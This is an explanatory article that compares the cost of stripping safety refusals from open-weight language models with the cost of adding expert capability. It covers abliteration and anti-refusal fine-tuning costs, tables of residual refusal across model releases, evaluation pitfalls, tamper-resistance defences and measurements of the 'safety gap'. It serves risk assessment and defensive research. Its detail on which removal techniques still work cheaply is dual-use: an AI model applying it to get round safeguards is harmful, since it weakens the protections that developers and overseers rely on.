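# The cost of removing refusals from an open-weight AI model compared with the cost of adding expert capability

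## What the two modifications change and how their costs are counted

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The weights are the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how the model responds to a given text. Meta's Llama series and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers, and customers reach the model through a website or a programming interface. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found it excessively flattering. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than three million times a month. The Combating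 Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* includes in its definition of an open-weight model that nobody can recall the weights.

Anyone who has the model file can also continue training it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a relatively small set of data. Developers train most released models to refuse certain requests, whether or not the models could answer them. Refusal removal is any change to the weights that stops the model from refusing. Capability training is fine-tuning meant to raise domain capability, which is how well a model performs the tasks of a specialist field when it does not refuse. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI make the same distinction in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), using the terms "anti-refusal training" and "domain-specific capability training". The definition of domain capability includes "when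 it does not refuse" because a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero on most tests, so a higher score after fine-tuning could come from either change.

### A known answer and a missing one

The Human Phenotype Ontology is a catalogue of nearly 19,000 medical signs and symptoms, each with its own code. The code for ataxia, a loss of muscular coordination, is HP:0001251. Two hypothetical models both fail to supply it. One has the code stored in its parameters, but its developer has trained it to decline questions about medical coding. The other answers the question but gives a wrong number.

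Repairing the first model means changing one behavior. The training data doesn't need to include the codes, because they are already in the weights. The second model has to be trained on each code separately, first HP:0001251 for ataxia, then the code for tremor, and so on, because one code can't be worked out from another.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, made the second kind of repair by fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 of these term–code pairs, each phrased five ways. The model got 22 of the 800 right (2.8%) before training and 71.9% right after twenty passes through the data. In a parallel run on the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes and proteins, they trained on 400 pairs and withheld another 400. Of the withheld pairs that the model initially got wrong, it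 got only 5.8% right at any point. Arbitrary codes are an extreme case, and a skill or a body of connected facts should carry over to new questions better than this. Still, the experiment shows why adding missing knowledge requires data, because the trainer has to supply the facts more or less one by one.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a theoretical account of the same difference, which they describe as the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one. If a learner is choosing among *m* possible rules, one example that fits only one of them removes log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty. In their illustration, a model can already respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", all of which are correct, and one sample answer shows which kind the questioner wants. Answering or declining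 a request looks like a choice of this kind, though Donoway and colleagues do not model refusals.

Teaching behaves differently. If a task has *n* separate concepts and training examples arrive at random, the expected number of examples needed to see every concept at least once is

*n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), or roughly *n* ln *n*.

For 800 codes that comes to about 5,800 random examples. Someone who already has the list can write just 800, so knowledge of the subject can substitute for more data. Donoway and colleagues offer both as toy models for building intuition, not as measurements of a real network.

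For measurements there is Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. The hypothesis in the title holds that a language model learns nearly all it knows in pretraining, the long first stage on terabytes of text, and that later training only brings this knowledge to the surface. To test it they define the complexity of a task T, at a target score δ, for someone who already holds a model with weights θ:

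C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P that, given θ, scores at least δ on T.

A low value means the model needs very little added information. On a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3, to 72.2%.

The 545-byte figure is startlingly small, but it counts only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. The experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusals. Earlier critics of the hypothesis had objected that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best performance, and the new results partly support them. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of 151 kilobytes, and far larger programs barely improved on that. The smallest model tested, SmolLM3, did not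 level off on the same problems until its program reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

### Abilities that are present but poorly drawn out

A model that neither refuses a question nor lacks the answer entirely may know it only partly. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested for this by asking the model for each code fifty times before training, with some randomness in its answers. They counted a code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. The model learned latent codes after an average of 2.9 passes through the data, and the others after 11.4. By the end, it had learned 98.4% of the latent codes and 69.7% of the others. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) had already reported that models fit unknown general facts much more slowly than known ones.

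Where an ability is present in this weak form, very small interventions can improve performance substantially. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a performance gap, and *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance. Both describe favourable cases. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) report that people have drawn out such abilities long after a model's release, when the developer had finished its own tests.

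This middle case makes the cost of adding a capability hard to measure. Training may be inexpensive because the subject is easy to teach or because the model already had some of the ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training starts. The cleanest way to separate them is to use a model whose developer kept the subject out of its training data from the beginning.

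### What goes into the bill

Six items cover the cost of either modification. Some of them fall only on the first person to make the change.

| Item | What it counts | Does someone who copies the finished model pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Finding, writing, buying or generating training examples | No |
| Computing | Processor time for training, in GPU-hours (one hour of work by one AI processor) | No |
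| Machine-learning skill | People who can set up a training run and repair it when it fails | Only enough to load and run a model |
| Subject expertise | People who know the field well enough to choose examples and mark answers | Only to judge the output |
| Testing | Measuring whether the change worked and what it damaged | Optional, at the copier's own risk |
| Hardware to run the result | Memory and processors for using the altered model | Yes, in full |

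Removing refusals takes almost no subject expertise because it adds no facts, while adding capability takes a good deal, much of it for preparing the training data. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Casper and colleagues observe that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether obtaining the data is a meaningful bottleneck.

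Testing is the cost most easily forgotten. After refusal removal, the tester measures the residual refusal (the share of harmful test requests that the model still declines) and checks whether the model has become worse at everything else. After capability training, the tester measures the target skill, often through a proxy benchmark (a test of harmless knowledge that stands in for a hazardous subject), and checks whether new facts have displaced old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a rapid collapse of earlier knowledge in the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new facts, when the model learns very little of the new material. The earlier knowledge recovers only with longer training. To detect such losses, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) scores three sets of questions separately: facts the model already had and saw again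 in training, facts new to it, and old facts that training left out. A tester who checks only the new facts will miss any loss of old ones.

Open weights differ most from ordinary software development in the right-hand column of the table. Someone who alters a released model can publish the altered copy, called a derivative model, just as the developer published the original. The first maker bears all six costs once, and everyone afterwards pays only for a download and hardware. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, so for many popular models the first maker's cost of removing refusals, which has been falling anyway, no longer matters to a newcomer. A published specialist model would likewise cost no more to copy than any other model of its size, but a suitable one is less likely to exist. One model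 without refusals serves people with many different purposes, while a person who wants a model with an unusual skill may find that nobody has made one.

### From parameters and tokens to dollars

Two formulas turn the size of a training run into money. The first gives the number of arithmetic operations:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. If the data pass through the model three times, D counts them three times. The second formula gives the price:

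dollars ≈ C ÷ (s × u) × p

In this formula, s is the processor's top speed in operations per hour, u is utilisation, the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and p is the price of one processor for one hour. The division alone gives GPU-hours. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the speed of Nvidia's H100 processor at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, and its purchase price at about $30,000. Utilisation is well below 100% in practice. The developers of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, reported 48%.

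The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *CWM* (2025), the report on an open-weight coding model, gives a short derivation. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result, which is two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs. The total is six operations per parameter for each token.

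The formula is an approximation that leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the text. *CWM* puts attention at a further 6 × S × d × L operations per token, for texts of S tokens and a model with L layers of width d. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* drops this term because it is small when d is much larger than a twelfth of S, but that condition fails for very long documents. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards good results, also takes compute to produce the attempts, at about two operations per parameter for every token written. Papers also differ on which parameters to include in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) identifies two conventions, one that counts every parameter and one that omits the tables for converting words into numbers. *Logarithmic-time Schedules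 for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that the choice of compute formula visibly shifts the trend lines researchers fit to their results. In a dollar estimate, uncertainty about u and p will usually matter far more than all of these differences.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

Reasonable cost figures for the same model can differ widely, as they do for BLOOM. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the final training run at $1.99 million if the developers had rented processors from a cloud company, and at $0.8 million if they had owned them and counted only depreciation and electricity. Allocating the project's grant by energy use gave $1.2 million. The reported cost, including experiments, was $3 million.

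Other figures are estimates or assumptions rather than records of spending. *Skill over Scale* (2023) gives $1,600 as the price of a language model for software engineering, but its developers trained it for 30 days on four processors they already had. They calculated the price by applying the rental rate of a different, faster processor to those 2,880 GPU-hours and adjusting for speed. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports computing estimated with the 6ND formula, not measured processor time. The seven-figure computing budget in Wallace and colleagues' paper is an assumption about what a capable adversary could afford. Studies of tampering are also hard to compare because, as Casper and colleagues note, they measure effort variously in tokens, training steps or computing. Steps can be converted into tokens only if a study reports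 the number of tokens per step.

The figures also omit some development costs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a frontier model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run, and that research staff account for 29–49% of development cost in the four models they examined. They did not count the cost of acquiring data. Those shares come from some of the largest projects in the industry and will not apply to a small fine-tuning job, where the omitted salaries can easily exceed the published total. At the median pay Cottier and colleagues assumed, $330,000 a year, one week of a researcher's time costs about $6,300, roughly four times the stated cost of the software-engineering model.

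## Removing refusals: measured costs from Llama 2 to Kimi K2.5

Most published costs for removing refusals cover the computing for one successful run, and they are small. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) worked on the 70-billion-parameter conversational version of Meta's Llama 2. They cut its refusals on 783 harmful test requests from 618 to 3, using one processor and spending less than $200, including the processor's rental. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) reported removing refusals from Llama 3 for under $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model, using about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model, using about 18,000.

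At face value, the price of altering a 70-billion-parameter model fell eightyfold in the eight months between the two papers. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true ratio could be larger or smaller, and the two models differ in more than their release date. Over a longer period, Volkov reports that the GPU time required fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. He attributes the fall to better algorithms and predicts a further two- to tenfold reduction for 2025.

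The amount of data needed has fallen as well. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, says the more recent methods need a few hundred prompts and a single processor. (Abliteration means removing refusals by editing the weights directly, without the usual fine-tuning.) Young's own runs, on models of 22 to 32 billion parameters, took a median of 18 minutes with one type of edit and 81 minutes with another. At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour, those runs cost $1.50 and $6.75. Each run consisted of a hundred attempts, from which Young kept the best, so these figures include trial and error that the price of a single attempt would leave out.

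The 2026 figure for Kimi K2.5, a very large model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is less certain because it comes from secondary accounts of *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026). According to those accounts, under $500 of computing and about ten hours of an expert's work reduced refusals from 100% to 5% on a benchmark of harmful requests and left the model's capability nearly intact. Experiments by Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin on the earlier Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, are separate evidence that size alone does not prevent removal. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, cites them in his commentary for CTC Sentinel (2026).

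If the Kimi K2.5 figures are right, the labour cost more than the computing. At the researcher's pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed, ten hours come to about $1,600, which would bring the total to roughly $2,100. The Llama papers don't give enough detail to estimate labour costs. Lermen and colleagues say that one engineer did most of the work "in a reasonable amount of time", and Volkov gives no hours at all. The later model is also more than ten times the size, and nobody has published a like-for-like cost comparison, so the rise from $2.50 to $500 is not evidence that refusals have become two hundred times harder to remove.

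Removal is also quick in calendar time. Volkov notes that it took 20 days for someone to publish a high-quality copy of Llama 3 70B without refusals. Hadley writes that people have removed refusals from large open-weight models within days of release.

### Whether newer models resist better

Kimi K2.5's residual refusal rate, the share of requests it still refused after modification, was 5%. A residual rate is informative only when compared with the starting rate. Llama 2-Chat refused 79% of the 783 requests before modification, so a residual rate of 79% on that test would have meant that no refusals had been removed, and a rate of 40% would have meant that about half had.

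If developers were getting better at building refusals in, the same amount of work should leave a higher residual in newer models. The developer of a recent editing technique had given some reason to expect this, claiming that older techniques, which work easily on older models, were often failing on the latest generation. Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each pair an earlier and a later release from the same family.

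Every model went through three or four techniques of the older type and one of the newer type. All of them had the same nominal number of attempts and the same limit on how far the altered model's output could drift from the original's. Young then gave each edited model 972 harmful prompts and had a separate AI model, the judge, label every response as a refusal or not. The editing process had not used these prompts, apart from 44 that turned out to overlap. The table gives the refusal rate of each pair before editing, and then how many percentage points higher or lower the newer release's refusal rate was than the older one's after editing.

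| Older and newer release | Refusal before editing | Newer minus older, older type of edit | Newer minus older, newer type of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% and 89.9% | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% and 89.3% | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% and 84.1% | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7% and 73.6% | −1.2 | −0.7 |
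| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% and 88.5% | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After the older type of edit, the newer releases kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than their older counterparts. After the newer type, they kept between 26 points less and 34 points more. In each of the four larger pairs, at least one technique left the newer model with no more refusal than the older one.

Some of the increases have little to do with resistance to editing. The newer small Qwen model refused 16.4 points more than its predecessor before any editing and 17.3 points more after the older type of edit, so nearly all of the difference existed before the edit. Mistral raised refusals by 17.9 points between the two releases of Mistral Small, but editing removed that entire increase, leaving the newer model refusing slightly less than the edited older one.

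The OLMo pair is the best evidence of real resistance to refusal removal. The two releases refused almost equally often before editing, but after the older type of edit, the newer release refused 36.9 percentage points more often than its predecessor. The newer technique left little difference between them, with Olmo-3.1-32B refusing 10.8% of the prompts and its predecessor 13.3%. On Gemma-4-31B, one older technique failed, leaving refusal at 90.1%, while the newer technique reduced it to 0.6%. An audit that used only the older technique would have greatly overstated the model's robustness.

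The results also vary by chance, because the search for a good edit starts from random choices. When Young repeated the runs on the small Qwen pair with a different random start, residual refusal changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point difference under the newer type of edit disappeared. The four larger pairs had only one run per technique. Young used two methods to estimate this variation, and the OLMo increase was the only raw difference between releases that stood out under both. Another person's copy of Qwen3.8-27B, made with the newer technique on the same default settings, refused 26.4% of the prompts, against 40.4% for Young's copy. The +34.4 in the table is based on the 40.4% figure.

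The results also depend on the test prompts. Young took 772 from four public collections and compiled the other 200, all requests for malicious code. Gemma's small increase of 4.7 points under the older type of edit is an average across both sets. The newer release still refused 49.3 points more of the code requests than the older one did, but 6.8 points fewer of the public prompts. A developer may well have strengthened refusals in one subject and neglected the others, which an overall percentage would not show.

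How much refusal remains also depends on how much work goes into removing it, and Young measured it after a fixed amount. Of eight altered copies that other people had already published, four refused less than Young's best version of the same model. The best published copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, against 14.0% for Young's best, and for Olmo-3.1-32B the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. These copies had drifted further from the originals than Young's limit tended to allow, but their average scores on ordinary tests were within a point of the originals'. Young's figures for remaining refusals are therefore upper bounds. A newer model that still refuses 14% of the prompts after half an hour of processing may refuse almost none after a few more hours, which would cost perhaps $20 on one processor.

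The OLMo pair supports the developer's claim about newer models, Gemma supports it more weakly, and Qwen and Mistral don't support it. Five pairs are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but they show that removing refusals from newer open-weight models has not become reliably expensive.

### Checking the result

The easiest way to measure residual refusal is to search the model's responses for stock phrases of apology and refusal. Lermen and colleagues used this method and acknowledge that it only approximates the true count. Across Young's 42 edited models, phrase counts taken from the opening of each response differed from the judge's labels by an average of 7 points per model. The errors went in both directions, so the overall difference was only half a point. A 7-point error is larger than the whole residual refusal claimed for Kimi K2.5.

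Phrase matching is a less reliable way to count refusals once a model has been edited. Young measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For complete responses, the kappa between phrase matching and the judge was 0.73 on the original models and 0.39 on the edited ones. One reason is that an edited model may answer a request at length and then add a warning. Phrase matching counts such a response as a refusal because of the warning, while the judge counts it as compliance.

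The judge is also an imperfect measure. In earlier research that Young cites, its agreement with human labels was 0.61, better than the 0.37 for phrase matching, but nobody has checked it against human labels on edited models. Young recommends that for each pair of releases humans label 100 responses on which the automatic measures disagree and 50 on which they agree. At two minutes a response, that would take five hours and cost about $800 at the researcher's pay used above, compared with a few dollars for the edit itself.

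A refusal count also doesn't measure what the model does instead of refusing. Volkov warns that the usual success measure counts attempts to reply, so a model that produced gibberish would score well. Young ran the larger models' unrefused responses through a second classifier, which labelled 75.1% of them harmful and the rest not harmful.

Someone who only wants a model that answers can try a few requests and skip most of this checking. It is needed by people who must know how much refusal is left, mainly developers and government testers, who would have to repeat it for each new release. Young suggests a minimum audit of two types of edit, two runs of each, prompts from more than one source and two automatic judges. The 31 timed runs on the larger models in the study took 18.1 hours of processing, which would cost around $90 at $5 an hour, and second runs would have roughly doubled that.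 The audit would still miss anything that appears only in longer exchanges or when a model reasons before answering. Young tested one response per prompt, with reasoning switched off.

### Losses that go unnoticed

The early papers reported that removing refusals did almost no damage to the models. Lermen and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat 70B's score rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 82% to 83% on a test of common-sense sentence completion. Volkov also found minimal change on exam-style questions. These results are believable, but multiple-choice questions are an undemanding test of a model that people use to write programs or carry out long tasks.

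Young used five tests covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and code. For the 42 edited models in the main comparison, the average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. These averages can hide a large loss on a single test. For example, one edited OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points on a programming test. A corrected version of an older technique, which Young ran as a control, removed an extra 19.9 points of refusal from Gemma-4-31B, but the model lost 9.7 points on a knowledge test and 53 points on a programming test. The knowledge score alone would not have shown that the model could barely program any more.

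Both of these damaged models had stayed within the drift limit. That limit applied to a quick measurement at the very start of each response, which had essentially no correlation with capability loss across the edited models. A slower measurement over whole responses did correlate with it. Someone removing refusals is therefore likely to be monitoring a number that doesn't reveal the damage, and would have to pay for a wider set of tests to find it.

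Some side effects may not appear in any capability score. Young's review of earlier work includes a report that models made more optimistic decisions after their refusals were removed, on a task they had never refused. Hadley also cautions that edited models can behave quite differently from the originals. But 41 of the 42 edited models refused fewer harmless requests than before, which gives people with no bad intentions a reason to want such a model.

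These losses matter if the maker needs a fully capable model, but they aren't a natural barrier to removing refusals. Most of Young's edited models lost little, and the best of the published copies lost less than a point. The maker has to produce several versions and discard the bad ones, which takes testing time more than computing power.

### Hardware for the largest models

Lermen and colleagues needed one processor because a 70-billion-parameter model, compressed to one byte per parameter, fits into 70 to 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model at the same compression takes about 1,000 gigabytes. The H200 processors in Young's study have 141 gigabytes each, so the model would need eight of them to hold its weights, with a little memory left over.

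Most individuals cannot afford to buy eight processors. Even at $30,000 each, the price that *GATE* gives for the older H100, they would cost $240,000, not including the rest of the machine. Renting eight processors for twelve hours at $5 an hour each would cost $480. That is in line with the figure for Kimi K2.5, but it is an illustration, not a record of what the model's evaluators rented.

For models of this size, keeping the same eight processors running for a month afterwards would cost nearly $29,000, many times the price of removing the refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because both serving and fine-tuning them take substantial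 computing and expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern.

Hadley accepts that a model of 2.8 trillion parameters is too large for anyone's home hardware, but he calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". One operator with enough processors could remove the refusals from such a model and sell access to it from a permissive jurisdiction, and customers would need only an account. That seems right, but a commercial service on dozens of rented processors would be more visible to outsiders because it has suppliers, bills and customers, whereas a private copy of a small model leaves no trace. Hadley wants the companies that supply the processing to check who is running, at scale, models with their refusals removed.

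### Defences that raise the price

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove before they publish a model. Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make harmful tampering sufficiently difficult. A defence should therefore be measured by how much it costs to remove. Tse and colleagues say the goal is to make the effort of removal closer to that of full retraining than to that of a few fine-tuning steps.

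A more modest defence that multiplied the cost by a hundred would raise it from $2.50 to $250 for Llama 3 70B and from $500 to $50,000 for Kimi K2.5. A cost of $250 would deter almost nobody, but $50,000 would deter hobbyists and might delay the first public copy by weeks or months. To prevent a public copy altogether, the defence would have to deter everyone willing to publish one, because others can download it once it is public. A defence might therefore be most useful on a large model soon after release, when no copy without refusals exists yet and the delay gives other people time to prepare.

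In laboratory tests, defences can work against the attacks they were designed to stop. In the studies Young reviews, one defence reduced an attack's success rate on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 53% to 10%. Another limited the fall in refusals to at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for undefended models. Defences can be less effective against other attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simpler attacks raised success rates against two defences from generally below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Their own added countermeasure reversed only part of the increase.

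The results range widely, from 16% to 96%, and at the low end the defence still helped. But an attacker can use the cheapest method that works. If a developer makes fine-tuning a thousand times more expensive but leaves a five-dollar alternative open, removal costs five dollars. Tse and colleagues warn that evaluation methods can also lead reviewers to overestimate how durable these defences are. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s view that tamper-resistant training is promising but has so far proved hard to make robust.

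Another approach is to filter the text a model first learns from. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that leaving out whole fields of science or engineering can build more durable safeguards, but that filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. This fits the difference between lacking knowledge and refusing to share it. A developer can leave out the material that teaches a body of knowledge, but no comparable omission would make a model's refusals permanent.

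Hadley wants models to be built so that removing refusals also destroys their abilities, but he says no open-weight laboratory has convincingly demonstrated this in public. Until one does, he asks developers to try removing refusals from their own models before release and to publish the results. He knows of no major release that came with such a test, although OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, in which Wallace and colleagues trained the company's own model to stop refusing, is close. Hadley estimates that a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether a frontier model's refusals can be removed. At $6,300 per researcher per week, a team of four working for three weeks would cost about $76,000 in pay. That is far more than any of the removals described here cost, but very little compared with the cost of developing the model.

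## What a model can do once it no longer refuses: the Safety Gap study and Kimi K3

A model that answers every request may still answer many of them badly. Compliance is the share of requests that a model attempts, and competence is how often those attempts succeed. On a test where a refusal scores zero,

overall score = compliance × competence on the requests attempted.

Removing refusals should raise the first factor and leave the second where it was. To check that, a study has to measure them separately.

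Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, did so with a programming task. They wanted examples of insecure code to train programs that detect security flaws, so they asked three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to add a specified flaw to each of 70 safe pieces of code. The 14-billion-parameter model refused every time. With its refusals removed, it attempted every task and succeeded on 88% of one collection of code samples and 97% of the other.

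The 3-billion-parameter model had rarely refused even before its refusals were removed. Removing them did not improve its success rates, which went from 32% to 25% on the first collection and from 50% to 48% on the second, changes small enough to be due to chance. When it failed, it often copied the safe code unchanged and added a comment, or altered the wrong part of the program.

The middle model, with 7 billion parameters, refused 73% of the requests in the first collection and succeeded on 81% of those it attempted. After its refusals were removed, it attempted every request and succeeded on 90%. Its success rate before the removal was therefore a fair predictor of its rate afterward, although the 81% is based on only about 16 attempts. The largest model had answered none of the requests before the removal, so it had no earlier success rate to use as a predictor.

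### Ten sizes of Llama and Qwen

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI made a similar comparison for biology, chemistry and computer security, using Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The ideal test would ask a model realistic hazardous questions and compare its answers with those of experts. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they took three separate measurements instead.

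The Safety Gap study measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover subjects close to dangerous ones. It counted whichever letter from A to D the model gave the highest probability as the answer, so even if the model would have refused to write one, its knowledge was still measured. To test compliance, the study used 1,111 harmful open-ended requests written with the help of one AI model, and a second model judged whether each response complied. To test quality, a third model rated the answers to 100 trivia questions, which give no reason for refusal.

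Dombrowski and colleagues multiply knowledge by compliance to get what they call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is how much this rises when the refusals are removed. In biology, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.75 × 0.43 = 0.32 before removal and 0.74 × 0.99 = 0.73 afterwards, a gap of 0.41. The table gives the biology results before and after removal in per cent, and the gaps in percentage points, calculated from the rounded scores.

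| Model | Knowledge | Compliance | Answer quality | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 57 → 56 | 2 → 67 | 80 → 81 | 36 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 66 → 66 | 3 → 85 | 89 → 87 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 73 → 74 | 0 → 98 | 93 → 92 | 73 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 82 → 82 | 18 → 99 | 97 → 98 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B* | 85 → 85 | 3 → 80 | 97 → 92 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B* | 51 → 45 | 74 → 51 | 69 → 55 | −15 |
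| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 67 → 65 | 75 → 92 | 87 → 82 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 75 → 74 | 43 → 99 | 93 → 93 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 81 → 81 | 20 → 100 | 95 → 94 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 84 → 84 | 21 → 98 | 97 → 97 | 65 |

\* Refusals removed by fine-tuning, because direct editing of the weights did not produce a usable model. The other rows show edited models.

Removing refusals hardly changed the models' knowledge scores. Dombrowski and colleagues edited nine models, including a second 70-billion-parameter Llama that the table omits, and tested each in three subjects. Across these 27 comparisons, scores fell by at most two points and rose by at most one. Compliance rose by as much as 98 points in the same models. These results suggest that removing refusals gives users access to knowledge a model already has, without adding to it.

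Fine-tuning damaged the models more than editing did. When the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 51 examples to remove its refusals, its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed at 73%, but the quality of its trivia answers fell from 93% to 70%. The edited version scored 92% on trivia.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident. After training on just 50 harmless examples, some of which were refusals, the 8-billion-parameter Llama went from complying with almost none of the biology requests to complying with 74% of them. Someone who pays for capability training for a legitimate purpose may therefore weaken the model's refusals at no extra cost.

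### Why the gap widens with size

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. Their figures broadly support this, though the trend isn't smooth. The gap for the edited Llamas peaks at 8 billion parameters, because the original 70-billion-parameter model already complied with 18% of the requests. Among the versions fine-tuned on the 51 examples, the gaps are 32, 45, 53, 49 and 65 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

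Greater knowledge explains only part of why the gap widens as models get larger. Between the 1.5- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, the gap grew by 55 points. About 33 of those points come from the larger original model refusing more, which lowers the starting figure, and the other 22 from the larger altered model being more capable. Among the Llama models, the edit worked better on the bigger ones. From 1 to 8 billion parameters, knowledge after refusals were removed rose by about a third, while compliance rose by nearly half.

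The score after removal is therefore more useful than the gap for estimating what an altered model can do. It is 38% for the smallest Llama and 81% for the 70-billion-parameter one. These scores understate the difference because guessing among four answers scores 25%. With the usual correction for guessing, the biology scores are about 41% for the edited 1-billion-parameter model and 76% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

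The multiplication is also valid only if a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on related harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if it is less accurate on the dangerous ones, their measure overstates its capability. They studied two families of models, and none of the models had safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning. A bigger limitation is that the questions were multiple-choice, so the 405-billion-parameter Llama's 85% score in biology is weak evidence that it could carry out a long piece of work.

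### More compliance with little more skill

*Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026), which Young cites, tested small Qwen2.5 models on defensive security work, such as repairing vulnerable code and classifying flaws. The study suppressed refusals while the models ran, without changing their weights. The average task score rose from 0.46 to 0.50, and compliance with harmful requests outside the permitted work rose from 0.10 to 0.47.

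These two results come from different prompts, 30 security tasks and ten harmful requests. The task score had little room to rise because the unaltered models refused only 17% of the security tasks. If they had attempted those tasks and done as well on them as on the rest, the average would have reached about 0.55. Even the small gain is doubtful, because the same kind of intervention lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models in a smaller pilot. The rise in harmful compliance is larger but rests on few responses. Across all three models, 3 of 30 responses complied before the intervention and 14 of 30 did after.

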